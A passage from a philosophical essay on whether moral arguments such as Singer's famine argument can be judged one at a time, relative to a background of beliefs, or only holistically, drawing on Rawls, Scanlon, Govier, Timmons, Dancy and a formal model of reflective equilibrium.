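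Intuitionism provides the foundations that the argument-by-argument view needs for one-way support, but it doesn't settle where that support begins. Sidgwick began with abstract principles. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan treats our intuitive moral judgments as foundations, although further reflection can defeat them. Someone who follows McMahan may start from the judgment that the coat is permissible and reason one way to the falsehood of Singer's principle. She and Singer would still disagree, even though both would be arguing from foundations.

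Singer's practice also complicates his position. In 1972 he introduced his principle with the child in the pond, and most readers accept the principle because the case seems clear. He could say the case only helps them understand a principle that is credible without it. But then he has not yet given a reader who doubts the principle any reason to accept it, even if she agrees about the pond.

Finally, these tests for foundations require some attention to other beliefs. Sidgwick asks whether a claim conflicts with other apparent axioms and whether competent people reject it, and Huemer asks whether there are defeaters. A holist may say that this reintroduces coherence, but I think the intuitionist can resist that conclusion. A witness's testimony supports a verdict only if nobody has bribed him, but the absence of a bribe does not itself support the verdict. Likewise, other beliefs might be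 able to remove a self-evident premise's credibility without being the source of that credibility. Still, an assessor cannot tell from a premise alone whether it is credible.

### The arguments that reflective equilibrium needs

The method that is supposed to replace the argument-by-argument view also supports it. Rawls wrote in 1974 that wide reflective equilibrium seeks the conceptions that would survive consideration of "all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments for them". *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard seminar, quotes these words with emphasis. Anyone who uses this method needs some way to tell which arguments are reasonable.

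A standard argument against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, uses a case from H. J. McCloskey. A sheriff can prevent a lynch mob from killing half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. If utilitarianism is true, the sheriff should frame him. But framing him would be wrong, so utilitarianism is false. Singer grants that arguments of this form are effective as long as nobody challenges the judgment about the case, but he adds that they do not establish that judgment. A utilitarian who hears the argument can give up her theory or decide that the sheriff should frame the man. She faces this choice only because the argument is valid, and she has to see that it is valid before she can start adjusting her views.

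The Harvard handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* takes this further by asking when a person has to revise her beliefs. If she had to do so only when she *believed* that two of them conflict, she could reach equilibrium by being bad at logic or too lazy to look for conflicts. There would also be a regress like the tortoise's, since she would have to believe that her belief in the conflict conflicts with the rest, and so on. The handout concludes that, on the most plausible interpretation of the method, how she should revise her beliefs depends partly on facts that are not about her psychology. One such fact is whether a principle is inconsistent with a judgment, which a person discovers by assessing a single argument.

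Even the considered judgments that the method starts from often contain small arguments. The handout's example, "What he did was wrong because it hurt her", includes both a verdict and a reason. T. M. Scanlon (2003) says in *Rawls on Justification* that it is very rarely clear to us that something is wrong or unjust unless we have some idea what makes it so. So a person who collects her considered judgments has already accepted many claims about what supports what.

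A holist can answer that these verdicts on arguments are provisional, like everything else in the method. Goodman allowed us to change a rule of inference if it leads to results we won't accept. But we can revise one verdict about an argument only by relying on others for the time being. The method therefore requires judgments of conditional support as inputs, even if we later revise some of them. We use the method to work out whether anyone should believe an argument's conclusion, so we don't have to settle that in advance.

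### Whether the method adds anything

Critics question whether reflective equilibrium adds anything to the assessment of individual arguments if it requires a person to consider every plausible principle and assess the arguments for each. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, complained in 1982 that it only takes us back to the usual disputes about which arguments and theories are good. He concluded that it is "not a method in moral philosophy at all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

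Singer reached a similar verdict in 2005 by a different argument. He rejects reflective equilibrium as too conservative if it has to preserve most of our moral judgments. If it is wide enough to let us reject all of them, he has no objection to it but considers it "close to vacuous". A philosopher who builds an ethics on one indubitable axiom could then claim to be in wide reflective equilibrium. The method was once an alternative to foundationalism, but on this reading it includes foundationalism as a limiting case.

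Although Scanlon defends reflective equilibrium, he calls the charge of emptiness "largely correct", because the wide method can absorb other ways of justifying a moral view. For example, it allows self-evident principles if they show their self-evidence by prevailing over rival principles and over judgments that seem to conflict with them. But Scanlon denies that the method is vacuous, because it rules out two policies. One is declaring, before the comparison begins, that some class of judgments or principles is already justified on another basis. The other is leaving any class of considered judgments out of the comparison, for instance by deciding that intuitions about particular cases never count against a general principle.

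Scanlon's reply seems to me right about vacuity, and Singer's own view is the best evidence for it. The method forbids ignoring all ordinary moral judgments from the start, but allows someone to reject every one of them after considering them. Singer can object that considering them is a waste of time, but he would then be objecting to a method with some content. Sandberg (2011) also defends reflective equilibrium against the 2005 essay, partly by examining Singer's approach in *Practical Ethics*.

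If Raz is right, a reader who has assessed all the relevant arguments has nothing further to do under the name of reflective equilibrium. If Scanlon is right, she must assess each argument, but there are limits on how she may use the results. She may not accept Singer's conclusion simply because his principle looks self-evident, if she has not yet compared it with her judgments about coats and concert tickets. She also may not reject the principle because it conflicts with those judgments, unless she has considered what can be said for it. But Raz could agree, since comparing a principle with the objections to it is an ordinary part of assessing arguments. The two sides disagree less than the word "empty" suggests, and neither gives us a reason to stop judging arguments one at a time.

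### The duty to answer objections

Informal logicians began by assessing arguments one at a time, but they ran into the same problem and found reasons to look beyond the single argument. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, points out that an argument can pass the tests of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency and still have a false conclusion, since acceptable premises may be false and good grounds may fall short of proof. So one person may have a cogent argument for a claim while another has a cogent argument against it. A reader who assessed each argument alone would judge both to be good, even though their conclusions are incompatible.

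Johnson's remedy, developed most fully in *Manifest Rationality* (2000), is to count an argument as complete only if it meets the demand behind global sufficiency. He calls the part that meets this demand the dialectical tier. Govier's example is an argument that Canada should not sell a nuclear reactor to China. To be complete by Johnson's standard, it needs good reasons against the sale, replies to objections to those reasons, and some discussion of the alternatives. Johnson defends the requirement on the ground that the purpose of arguing is rational persuasion. An arguer will not rationally persuade someone who already disagrees if he ignores her reasons. This applies even when the argument is sound, because she may object to a true premise.

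There is evidence that people need the discipline. Govier describes interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people aged 14 to 70 what causes school failure and unemployment, and why ex-prisoners return to crime. Between 30 and 40 per cent could not describe a position different from their own, and half could not state an objection to their own view. The questions were about causes, so the study doesn't show how the same people would have done on moral questions, but I'd be surprised if they had done much better.

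Govier sees the appeal of the requirement but worries that nobody could satisfy it. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so if every argument needs a dialectical tier, the reply needs one too, and so does each reply to an objection against it. If each argument faced only two objections, the tenth round alone would require 1,024 replies. Govier calls this "a staircase that mounts forever", a phrase Johnson quotes in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* when he returns to his critics.

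Govier's own solution is to distinguish an argument from a *case*. The main argument consists of its premises and conclusion, and someone making a full case adds supplementary arguments that deal with objections and alternatives. Lacking these replies doesn't then make an argument incomplete. Even someone making a full case doesn't have to answer every objection, and Govier says that we must somehow separate the objections that merit a reply from those that don't. But this is hard to do without knowing what the audience already believes or what others have said on the subject.

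Aikin uses the idea of a defeater to determine which objections an arguer must answer. Arguments are supposed to give their hearers justification for accepting a conclusion. A defeater would take that justification away unless the arguer defeats it in turn, which is why arguments need a dialectical tier. On this account, the arguer has a duty to answer an objection only if it would remove the hearer's justification. She can stop once she has dealt with it, unless her reply meets a defeater of its own.

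Other philosophers, including Jonathan Adler and Robert Brandom, have tried to stop the regress by limiting what a challenger may demand. They hold that some claims need no defence when an opponent merely asks for a justification. In *Epistemic and Dialectical Regress* (2009), Rescorla holds that a speaker can owe a defence of every claim that someone challenges without creating a worrying regress, so no such exemption is necessary. One reason to agree is that a duty to answer each challenge when it comes does not require a speaker to have answered all possible challenges before speaking.

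The regress would be fatal to the argument-by-argument view if premises gave no support until the arguer had answered every objection, but nobody in this dispute needs to claim that. Still, the talk of duties can obscure a difference between valid and defeasible arguments. An objection to a valid argument must attack a premise, so the assessor can set it aside while she judges the inference. If the argument is defeasible, the objection may attack the inference itself, and she cannot say how good the inference is while ignoring an objection she knows to be serious.

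### Weighing separate reasons

Many moral arguments are defeasible in a way that the detective's example doesn't capture. Suppose someone argues that a doctor should tell a patient his diagnosis because the patient has asked to know, has a business to hand over, and will probably find out anyway. The arguer admits that the news will frighten him but thinks the reasons for telling him are stronger. The American philosopher Carl Wellman described this kind of reasoning in *Challenge and Response* (1971) and called it conductive. Its premises are separate reasons about the case, and they support the conclusion without proving it. In the fullest form, the arguer also mentions counterconsiderations, which are reasons on the other side, and claims that the reasons for the conclusion outweigh them. Wellman was mainly concerned with ethical reasoning about particular cases, and Govier later extended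 the idea to arguments on any subject.

Each reason in a conductive argument supports the conclusion separately. If the patient turns out to have sold his business already, the other two reasons still count in favour of telling him. The premises of Singer's famine argument, by contrast, support its conclusion only in combination. Without the premise that people in rich countries can prevent some of the suffering, the other three don't show that those people have a duty to send money.

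To assess a conductive argument, we check whether each reason is acceptable and relevant, and then judge whether the reasons together outweigh those against the conclusion. Govier's textbook treatment includes counterconsiderations that the arguer has left out, which seems unavoidable. If the patient said last year that he never wanted to hear bad news, the argument for telling him is weaker whether or not the arguer mentions it. An assessor who considers only what the arguer states would give the same mark to an arguer who had found all the important counterconsiderations and to one who had suppressed the most damaging of them.

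There is also no common scale for weighing moral considerations against each other. The British intuitionist philosopher W. D. Ross thought it self-evident that we have duties to keep promises, help others and avoid harming them. Each of these duties can give way to another. Ross held that when they conflict, our judgment about what we ought to do on balance lacks the certainty of the general principles. So even when an argument's premises are self-evident, we may be unable to tell whether they are enough to support its conclusion.

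The weight of a reason may also change with the circumstances. If an action would give someone pleasure, that is usually a reason in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure in his work is no reason to let him continue. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy concludes from such examples that a feature which counts for an action in one case may count against an action in another. A defender of fixed weights can reply that the original reason was badly described, and that only innocent pleasure counts. This reply often works, but the assessor has to know which description to use, and she learns this from her views about torture and many other things.

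Singer's two versions of his principle show how much difference weighing makes. The weaker version requires no weighing, so anyone who thinks a new coat has even slight moral significance can reject the fourth premise. Under the stronger version, the reader has to decide whether her pleasure in the coat is of *comparable* moral importance to what a refugee would lose without the money, and few people would find that hard. She would find it harder if the money were for her daughter's education. The argument would still be valid, but she would have to weigh a refugee's life against her daughter's prospects before deciding whether to accept the premise that nothing of comparable importance was at stake.

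## The intermediate view: an argument can be judged relative to an accepted background

A reader who weighs a refugee's life against her daughter's schooling draws on beliefs that Singer's essay never mentions, such as what parents owe their children. She can take most of what she believes for granted and ask what Singer's premises establish for someone who believes it. This suggests a position between the other two. Someone who holds it agrees with holists about what justifies a moral belief, and with informal logicians that we can judge arguments one at a time, as long as we say which other beliefs we are holding fixed.

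### One belief and the whole system

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), the philosopher Laurence BonJour defended a coherentist account of how beliefs about the physical world are justified. He had to explain why everyday justification looks unlike what coherentists describe. When someone challenges a belief, people give a reason, perhaps a reason for that reason, and then stop. Their justification seems to form a chain that ends, as foundationalists say it should.

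BonJour's explanation, which Hauptli (2013) sets out in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, is that people usually justify beliefs at a *local* level. They ask about one belief and take the rest of the system for granted, so they soon reach premises that everyone in the conversation accepts. At the *global* level, they ask whether the whole system is justified, and justification is no longer linear because beliefs support one another. An ordinary argument covers only the first of the four steps in a full justification, which is to infer the belief from others. The remaining steps are to show that the whole system coheres, argue that the system is therefore justified, and conclude that the belief is justified because it belongs to the system.

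BonJour later gave up coherentism. Susan Haack had objected that a coherentist cannot allow experience to bear on what we believe about the world, and she reports that he conceded the point. But the distinction between the two levels doesn't depend on coherentism about the global one. A foundationalist can also take a system for granted while she asks whether one belief in it is justified.

A further difficulty is that people may be wrong about what they believe. BonJour has to presume that a person's picture of her own system of beliefs is roughly accurate. Michael Williams, a critic of both coherentism and foundationalism, objected that an unjustified presumption can do nothing to justify the beliefs that depend on it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify a whole system, but it matters much less to someone who wants to judge one argument, because she can write down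 the beliefs she holds fixed and make her verdict conditional on them. If she has misdescribed what a particular reader believes, her verdict may still be correct for the background she wrote down, but it doesn't apply to that reader.

### Proof and justification

Rawls makes a similar point in the closing section of *A Theory of Justice*, where he contrasts proof with justification. The logical relations in a proof are the same for everyone. Justification, Rawls says, is "argument addressed to those who disagree with us", or to ourselves when we are undecided. It has to start from what the parties already share, so the same proof can justify a conclusion to one person and give another no reason to believe it. *Justification vs. proof* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, explains that justifying a claim means giving someone sufficient reasons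 to believe it.

Rawls expects the complaint that he is appealing to mere agreement, which varies between societies and changes over time. He answers that an argument has to start from some consensus to convince anyone, but grants that its force depends on what that consensus is like. He also thinks people may share more than they realise, and that moral philosophers should look for common ground where there seems to be none.

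Rawls insists that the starting points must not be the claims in dispute. One of his targets is the principle that society should maximise average well-being. Choosing this principle is risky for people in the original position, since they might turn out to be among the worst-off, so he could have ruled it out by stipulating that they refuse to take chances. But some philosophers defend the principle on the ground that such risks are reasonable. Rawls therefore says that the stipulation would make his method fruitless, because even a valid derivation of his principles from it would give those philosophers no reason to accept them.

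### Beliefs that need no defence for the moment

Contextualists about justification have a theory of why shared starting points can be good enough. They answer the regress problem by saying that a chain of reasons may end in beliefs that have no justification and, in the inquiry at hand, need none. In Williams's version, each kind of inquiry has its own fixed assumptions. A historian who asks whether a letter is genuine assumes that the world is more than five minutes old, and if she starts to doubt that, she is no longer doing history. Ziobrowski, in *Struktury uzasadniania. Część III. Kontekstualizm*, finds Williams's account novel and valuable but says one can doubt whether it shows how justification *ought* to work.

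The philosopher Mark Timmons, in *Outline of a Contextualist Moral Epistemology*, applies the idea to ethics. He agrees with Ross that we reason from several general moral claims, such as that lying is wrong and that hurting people is wrong, but he doesn't agree that these claims are self-evident. He calls them "contextually basic", meaning that people may rely on them in ordinary moral discussion without having reasons for them. He quotes a person who, when sociologists asked why integrity is important and lying is bad, answered, "I don't know. It just is." Timmons thinks it would be unfair to call this person irresponsible, because people have limited time and memory and nobody could collect evidence for everything they believe.

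This view still limits what people may believe. A responsible person has to check the obvious ways in which her belief might be mistaken, including some that she hasn't thought of but ought to know about. Suppose a man looks out of his window and believes he sees a goldfinch. He has never noticed that all the neighbourhood children now play with stuffed toy goldfinches, although everyone is talking about it. Nothing he believes gives him a reason for doubt, but Timmons says we can still criticise him, because he should have known about the toys. The person and her community must also regard a contextually basic belief as sound.

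Klampfer (2005), in *Contextualism and Moral Justification*, finds a strong case for contextualism in Timmons's later book, but describes its theses as "mind-boggling", including the claim that people can responsibly hold moral beliefs with no justification at all. It is even harder to see how such beliefs could justify others, and Timmons admits that he has not fully defended this claim. Someone who only wants to judge arguments can avoid the question by saying that an argument passes relative to a background, without deciding whether people are justified in holding that background or merely blameless for doing so.

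### A definition

The intermediate view, stated precisely, is this:

> Premises P suffice for a conclusion C relative to a background B if someone who holds B and accepts P should accept C rather than revise P or B.

B consists of the person's other beliefs, moral and non-moral. It may include beliefs that count for or against C, but it must leave out her opinion of C itself. Otherwise, anyone who began by denying C could dismiss every argument for it. The word "should" matters because a person who rejects C out of stubbornness doesn't show that the premises are insufficient.

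This standard differs from local sufficiency, where the assessor takes the premises for granted and every valid argument passes. Under this standard, a valid argument can fail because some readers would do better to give up a premise. The definition also covers arguments that are not valid, such as the detective's. Her ballistics report may suffice relative to her ordinary beliefs about guns, but not once her background includes the news of the theft.

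Suppose Ruth and Clara both read Singer's essay. Ruth believes that distance and nationality make no moral difference, and that people's opinions about their own spending mostly reflect self-interest. Clara believes that morality must leave people room for lives of their own, and that her calm judgments about strangers' purchases are good evidence of what is permissible. Each finds the essay persuasive as she reads, and is 80 per cent confident that all four premises are true. Leaving the essay aside, Ruth's background beliefs make the conclusion 50 per cent likely, while Clara's make it 5 per cent likely.

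Suppose neither reader has noticed that the premises entail the conclusion, and each treats the premises and the conclusion as unrelated. There are four possibilities, because the premises may or may not all be true and the conclusion may be true or false. We find the probability of each possibility by multiplying the probabilities of its two parts. Once a reader sees that the argument is valid, she must rule out the possibility that the premises are all true and the conclusion false, and scale up the other three until they add to 100 per cent.

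| Possibility | Ruth before | Ruth after | Clara before | Clara after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All premises true, conclusion true | 40% | 67% | 4% | 17% |
| All premises true, conclusion false | 40% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Some premise false, conclusion true | 10% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Some premise false, conclusion false | 10% | 17% | 19% | 79% |

Ruth ends up about 83 per cent confident of the conclusion and Clara about 21 per cent. They read the same valid argument and found its premises equally credible, but only Ruth should accept its conclusion. Even Ruth's confidence in the premises falls, from 80 to 67 per cent. The calculation is crude, because real readers don't have such exact degrees of belief, and thinking about the drowning child may affect their views of the premises and the conclusion together. But it shows how background beliefs can affect whether a reader should accept an argument's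 conclusion without affecting whether the argument is valid.

Clara still has to find a premise to reject. Her best choice may be the fourth, that going without luxuries gives up nothing morally significant. She can accept this for any one coat but deny it for all the coats, concerts and holidays in her life taken together. She would then have a limited duty to give. Ruth could reply that a person only ever faces one purchase at a time, and that each time a refugee needs the money more. To answer her, Clara must defend counting sacrifices over a whole life, and the essay's numbered premises do not settle whether we should.

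### One background, many, or all

The judgment that an argument's premises suffice relative to a background is informative only if the assessor states the background and somebody actually holds it. Saying that they suffice relative to *some* background tells the reader almost nothing. For example, the premise that hangmen dislike their work would suffice to show that we should abolish the death penalty, given the background belief that no one should ever have to do an unpleasant job.

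An argument's success means much more if its premises suffice across a wide range of backgrounds. In the calculation above, a reader who is 80 per cent confident of the premises should end up thinking the conclusion more likely than not if her background gives it a probability above one-sixth. If she were 95 per cent confident of the premises, the threshold would fall to about one in twenty-one, and Clara would just pass it. An author can therefore widen the range by finding premises that are harder to doubt.

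It makes more sense to measure the range by asking which existing moral traditions the argument would persuade. Counting backgrounds doesn't work, because anybody can invent thousands of slightly different ones. Rawls says something similar about his own list of rival theories of justice. He admits that any list is somewhat arbitrary, but says that one that includes the leading traditional theories is less arbitrary than one that leaves out obvious candidates. He also says that a longer and more systematic comparison would strengthen his case.

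It is far harder for an argument to be sufficient relative to *every* background than to be valid. Even "lying and theft are wrong, so lying is wrong" fails for somebody whose other beliefs give her strong reason to think lying is harmless, since she should give up the premise. An argument could be sufficient for everyone only if nobody could reasonably give up its premises. Some intuitionists think a few moral principles are like this, but Singer's second premise is not an obvious example.

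### Dancy's holism about reasons

Philosophers also use the word "holism" for a view Dancy holds about reasons, which concerns features of actions, whereas holism about justification concerns beliefs. On Dancy's view, a feature that counts in favour of one action may give no support to another. Pleasure can be a reason to do something, for example, but the torturer's pleasure in his work doesn't support torture. In another of Dancy's examples, my having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but if I find out that you stole it from the library, I no longer have any reason to return it to *you*.

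A person can accept either view without the other. A utilitarian might be a holist about justification, defending her theory by its fit with everything else she believes, and still hold that pleasure always counts in favour of an action. Someone else might think that the relevance of each feature changes from case to case, but that a sensitive person can see what is right in each case without inferring it from any system of beliefs.

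Dancy distinguishes reasons from the conditions that allow them to count. If I promised to help you move house, my promise is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is an *enabling condition*, not a second reason. If somebody had forced me with a threat, the promise would give me no reason to help. Philosophers often call a fact like the threat a defeater too, although it removes a reason to act, whereas the detective's defeater removed support for a belief.

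These conditions belong to the situation, so they are the same for every reader. If you stole the book, your ownership argument fails for both Ruth and Clara once they know the facts. An arguer can often deal with this kind of dependence by adding a premise, such as that the book was yours to lend. Clara and Ruth, by contrast, could agree about every fact concerning coats and refugees and still disagree about what morality may demand.

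The idea that some reasons have a default direction offers one way for an assessor who accepts Dancy's view to judge whether an argument's premises are relevant, even though some unmentioned fact could always reverse them. McKeever and Ridge (2007) examine this notion in *Turning on Default Reasons*. On this proposal, a promise counts in favour of keeping it unless something prevents it from doing so, whereas the colour of someone's shoelaces counts for nothing unless special circumstances make it matter. An assessor can then presume that a promise is relevant and look only for signs that something prevents it from counting. This fits the contextualist idea that we need not defend a belief until somebody gives us a reason to doubt it, but it doesn't tell the assessor how much the promise weighs against other considerations.

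### When the argument is aimed at the background

Singer says in the 1972 essay that our whole way of looking at moral issues needs to change, and with it the way of life that people take for granted. But if we hold Clara's background fixed, his argument fails for her, and we never ask whether that background should change. By the same test, early arguments against slavery would have failed in societies where nearly everyone took slavery for granted.

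Timmons offers a partial answer by distinguishing *engaged* contexts, in which people use their moral outlook to decide particular questions, from *detached* ones, in which they step back and examine the outlook itself. He imagines Nietzscheans who argue that democratic societies produce a false moral conscience. Someone who takes this challenge seriously cannot keep relying on the beliefs it attacks, but she may rely on them again when she has to decide whether to tell a friend the truth.

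For background-relative sufficiency, this means judging the argument again relative to a smaller background, one without the beliefs that the arguer disputes. In Clara's case, we would take out her belief that morality must leave people room for lives of their own, then ask whether her remaining views about rescue, fairness and bias support that belief or Singer's principle. An opponent of slavery could likewise appeal to what slaveholders already believed about pain, families and the treatment of innocent people.

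Timmons leaves open when a person must step back from her outlook, however, and this is a weakness, because a complacent reader could stay in an engaged context all her life and never face the challenge. Rawls's rule about contested premises helps when Clara is arguing with Singer, because she can't justify her view to him by assuming what he denies, but it helps less when she is deliberating alone. Stepping back also leaves her with less to judge by, since she has to set beliefs aside to do it. If she set them all aside, she would have no way to choose between accepting a conclusion and giving up a premise.

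### Whose background counts

A verdict that names its background is either correct or incorrect for everyone, so this view doesn't make the quality of an argument a matter of opinion, even though people start from different backgrounds. The Amish, as Timmons describes them, hold an ideal of *Gelassenheit*, or submission to God and the community, and so regard the pursuit of personal recognition as morally perverse. Someone might argue against accepting a prize on the grounds that it would single one person out for praise. An outsider who rejects *Gelassenheit* can agree with an Amish farmer that this is a good argument relative to an Amish background, even if they disagree about whether to accept prizes.

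It is harder to say which background a person ought to have. Timmons faces the charge that, on his view, people with outrageous moral beliefs could hold them responsibly if they had the right sort of upbringing. His requirement about what people ought to know rules out some of these cases. If Clara rejected Singer's third premise because she had never looked at the readily available evidence about famine relief, we could judge the argument relative to the background she would have if she had looked. But the requirement adds only information, and some people may keep outrageous values even when they know all the facts. Timmons says he is optimistic about answering the charge but leaves the work for later. *Appropriate Belief without Evidence* (Ashton 2015) defends a contextualism derived from Wittgenstein against the similar charge that it leads to relativism.

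The choice of background also depends on why we are judging the argument. Timmons borrows the American philosopher Richard Foley's idea that we judge the rationality of beliefs from different perspectives for different purposes. If we want to know whether Clara was reasonable to reject Singer's conclusion last year, we should use the beliefs she had then. If Singer wants to convince her now, he needs premises that they both accept. If we want to know whether the conclusion is true, neither is enough, and we have to assess Clara's background beliefs themselves.

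According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon responds to the problem of conflicting equilibria by denying that a person must be justified in her principles just because she is well informed and has searched for equilibrium conscientiously. When someone reaches a different equilibrium from ours, he says we should find out where we diverged. She may have started from different considered judgments, revised them differently, or considered principles we overlooked. At each point we can ask whether we made the better decision or should now change our minds. If both sets of decisions still look equally good, he thinks we should say that both views are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism.

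Ruth and Clara could benefit from this procedure, because they can trace their disagreement to a few beliefs about self-interest and the limits of duty. But each has to use her own standards to decide which of them made the better choice. Ruth will think Clara put too much trust in judgments about strangers' purchases, and Clara will think Ruth dismissed those judgments too quickly. The procedure shows them what they would have to settle, but doesn't guarantee that they can.

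The later Rawls looked for agreement that would survive such differences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that by the time he wrote *Political Liberalism* (1993), he had found an inconsistency in *A Theory of Justice* that required him to recast his argument for the stability of a just society. He now expected citizens of a free country to keep holding different moral and religious doctrines. He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which utilitarians, Kantians and members of various faiths all endorse the same liberal political principles, each for their own reasons.

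An overlapping consensus is an agreement on conclusions, so it doesn't require any single argument that suffices for everybody. A utilitarian might support religious freedom because it makes people happier, and a Christian because God wants sincere worship, but neither has to accept the other's argument. A conclusion can therefore have support across a wide range of backgrounds even if every argument for it suffices for only a few. Rawls meant the idea to apply to the political principles of a society, where people have to live under common rules. Ruth and Clara might join such a consensus on whether their government should pay for famine relief, and still disagree about whether Clara may buy a coat.

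## Does the standing of a conclusion change when beliefs outside the argument change?

Ruth and Clara disagreed over Singer's essay because, setting his argument aside, they gave his conclusion different probabilities, 50 per cent and 5 per cent. These numbers summarised everything else the two women believed, so the calculation didn't show how any particular belief, about rescue or fairness for example, could raise or lower them. Philosophers have since built formal models that represent each outside belief separately. With such a model, one can hold an argument fixed, change one belief outside it, and see what happens to the conclusion.

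### A score for a whole outlook

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond to the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too vague to follow. Their model represents a topic as a *sentence pool*, a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by a fixed list of deductively valid arguments. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences. Her *theory* is a set of sentences, called principles, that must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from them by the listed arguments.

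Their worked example has seven sentences, s1 to s7, to which they assign no meaning. The meanings added below come from the dispute over Singer.

| | Sentence | Given s1 | Given s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | People ought to prevent what is very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. | – | false |
| s2 | People must rescue anyone they find in danger, but otherwise their money is theirs to spend, and nobody may take it for relief. | false | – |
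| s3 | Healthy people ought to give blood. | true | open |
| s4 | It is wrong to buy a coat one does not need instead of giving to famine relief. | true | false |
| s5 | The passer-by ought to save the drowning child. | true | true |
| s6 | The nurse did nothing wrong in buying a concert ticket. | false | true |
| s7 | The state may not tax people to pay for famine relief. | open | true |

No one can consistently hold both s1 and s2, because they conflict over the coat and the ticket. On these readings, the links hold only if we make other assumptions, such as Singer's premise that luxuries have no moral significance.

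The model scores a person's commitments together with a theory on three measures. *Account* measures how well the commitments match the theory. For each sentence, the penalty is 1 if her commitments and the theory contradict each other, 1 if she holds a commitment that the theory doesn't entail, and 0.3 if the theory entails something on which she has no view. The last penalty gives her a reason to accept what her theory implies. *Faithfulness* compares her present commitments with her initial ones. The penalty is 1 for each initial commitment she has reversed or dropped, and new commitments add none.

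To turn either total into a score, we divide it by the number of sentences, here seven, and apply the function G(x) = 1 − x². Because x is squared, each further penalty point lowers the score by more than the one before. A total of one point lowers the score by about 2 per cent, two points by about 8 per cent, and three by about 18 per cent.

*Systematicity* is a matter of how much the theory implies from how few principles. We take the number of principles minus one, divide by the number of sentences in the theory's content, and apply G again. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1. The overall score is a weighted sum:

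> Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

A state is a *global optimum* if no other combination of commitments and theory scores higher from the same starting point. A global optimum is a reflective equilibrium if its commitments and theory are consistent with each other, and a *full* equilibrium if its commitments are exactly the theory's content.

### Revising in turns

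Suppose someone begins with commitments s3 to s7. She thinks that people ought to give blood, that buying the coat is wrong, that the passer-by must save the child, that the nurse may have her ticket, and that the state may not tax people for relief. These commitments are an odd mixture but don't contradict each other. She then revises her theory and her commitments in turn, each time making the change that raises Z most while the other stays fixed. Beisbart and colleagues report the states she passes through but not their scores, so the scores here were calculated by hand from their formulas.

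1. She looks for the best theory. Two candidates tie, s2 with s3 and s1 with s7, and the model picks one at random. Suppose it picks s2 with s3. This theory contradicts her about the coat, and it entails two sentences she has not yet accepted (s2 itself and the denial of s1), so the penalties for account add up to 1.6. The score is 0.970.
2. She adjusts her commitments to match the theory, and so decides that buying the coat is not wrong. The score rises to 0.987.
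3. She drops s3 from her principles. The theory is simpler but no longer entails her belief about giving blood. The score rises to 0.991.
4. She gives up the belief about blood as well, and reaches 0.992.

Another round changes nothing, so she has reached what the model calls a fixed point, which is also a full equilibrium. She adopts s3 as a principle and later discards it because G squares the penalties, which makes the same increase matter more when the penalties are already high. Leaving s3 out at the start would have raised them from 1.6 to 2.6. Leaving it out in the third step raises them only from 0 to 1, which is a smaller loss than keeping the extra principle.

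No step can lower the score, and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always stops. It can miss the best state because she never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on these seven sentences, 95 per cent of the fixed points were global optima, and 75 per cent of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, they used four chosen starting points and varied the weights at random, and the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent. These results show that the procedure is coherent and usually works on a very small, tidy topic, which is what its designers wanted to establish. They don't show how often a person would succeed with her actual moral beliefs.

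### One argument from three starting points

The argument "s1, so s4" leads from Singer's principle to the wrongness of buying the coat. It is valid throughout because the list of arguments never changes. The person also begins with s4 every time, so her initial opinion of the conclusion stays constant. The rows below differ only in what she thinks about the ticket and about giving blood. The scores, again worked out by hand, are for states in which s1 or s2 is the only principle and her commitments match its content exactly.

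| Initial commitments | Score with s1 | Score with s2 | Verdict on the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.992 | 0.992 | wrong in one optimum, not wrong in the other |
| s3, s4, s5, not-s6, s7 | 0.998 | 0.982 | wrong |
| s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.992 | 0.998 | not wrong |

In the middle row, keeping her belief about blood would raise the score for s2 slightly, to 0.985, but s1 would still score higher.

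Account and systematicity are perfect in all the states in the table, so the states differ only in faithfulness, which depends on how many of her initial commitments she has to give up. If she begins with all five judgments, she has to give up those about the ticket and the tax under s1, and those about blood and the coat under s2. If she initially thinks that the nurse did wrong, she has to give up only the judgment about the tax under s1, but three judgments under s2. If she has no opinion about giving blood, she has to give up only the judgment about the coat under s2, so she gives it up.

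Neither "people ought to give blood" nor "buying the coat is wrong" implies the other. They are connected only because Singer's principle accounts for both. A person who has never thought about blood donation has one fewer judgment for that principle to explain, which is enough to reverse her verdict on the coat. Holists have this kind of dependence in mind when they say that a conclusion's standing depends on beliefs outside the argument, and the model makes it exact.

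In the model, a change in her opinion of blood donation can change which conclusion about buying coats her beliefs support when she takes them together. She could be wrong about coats in any of these states. One might object that the morality of buying coats can't depend on anybody's opinion of blood donation, but the model doesn't imply that it does.

A better objection is that the model counts every commitment equally. If she is certain of her judgment about the coat and only mildly inclined to her other judgments, it seems unreasonable for her to give up the one about the coat first. Beisbart and colleagues accept that realistic cases need degrees of commitment, and say they left them out to limit the number of adjustable settings. Adding them would change some verdicts, but it would also mean that more outside beliefs could matter, because her confidence about the ticket or the tax would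 then count too.

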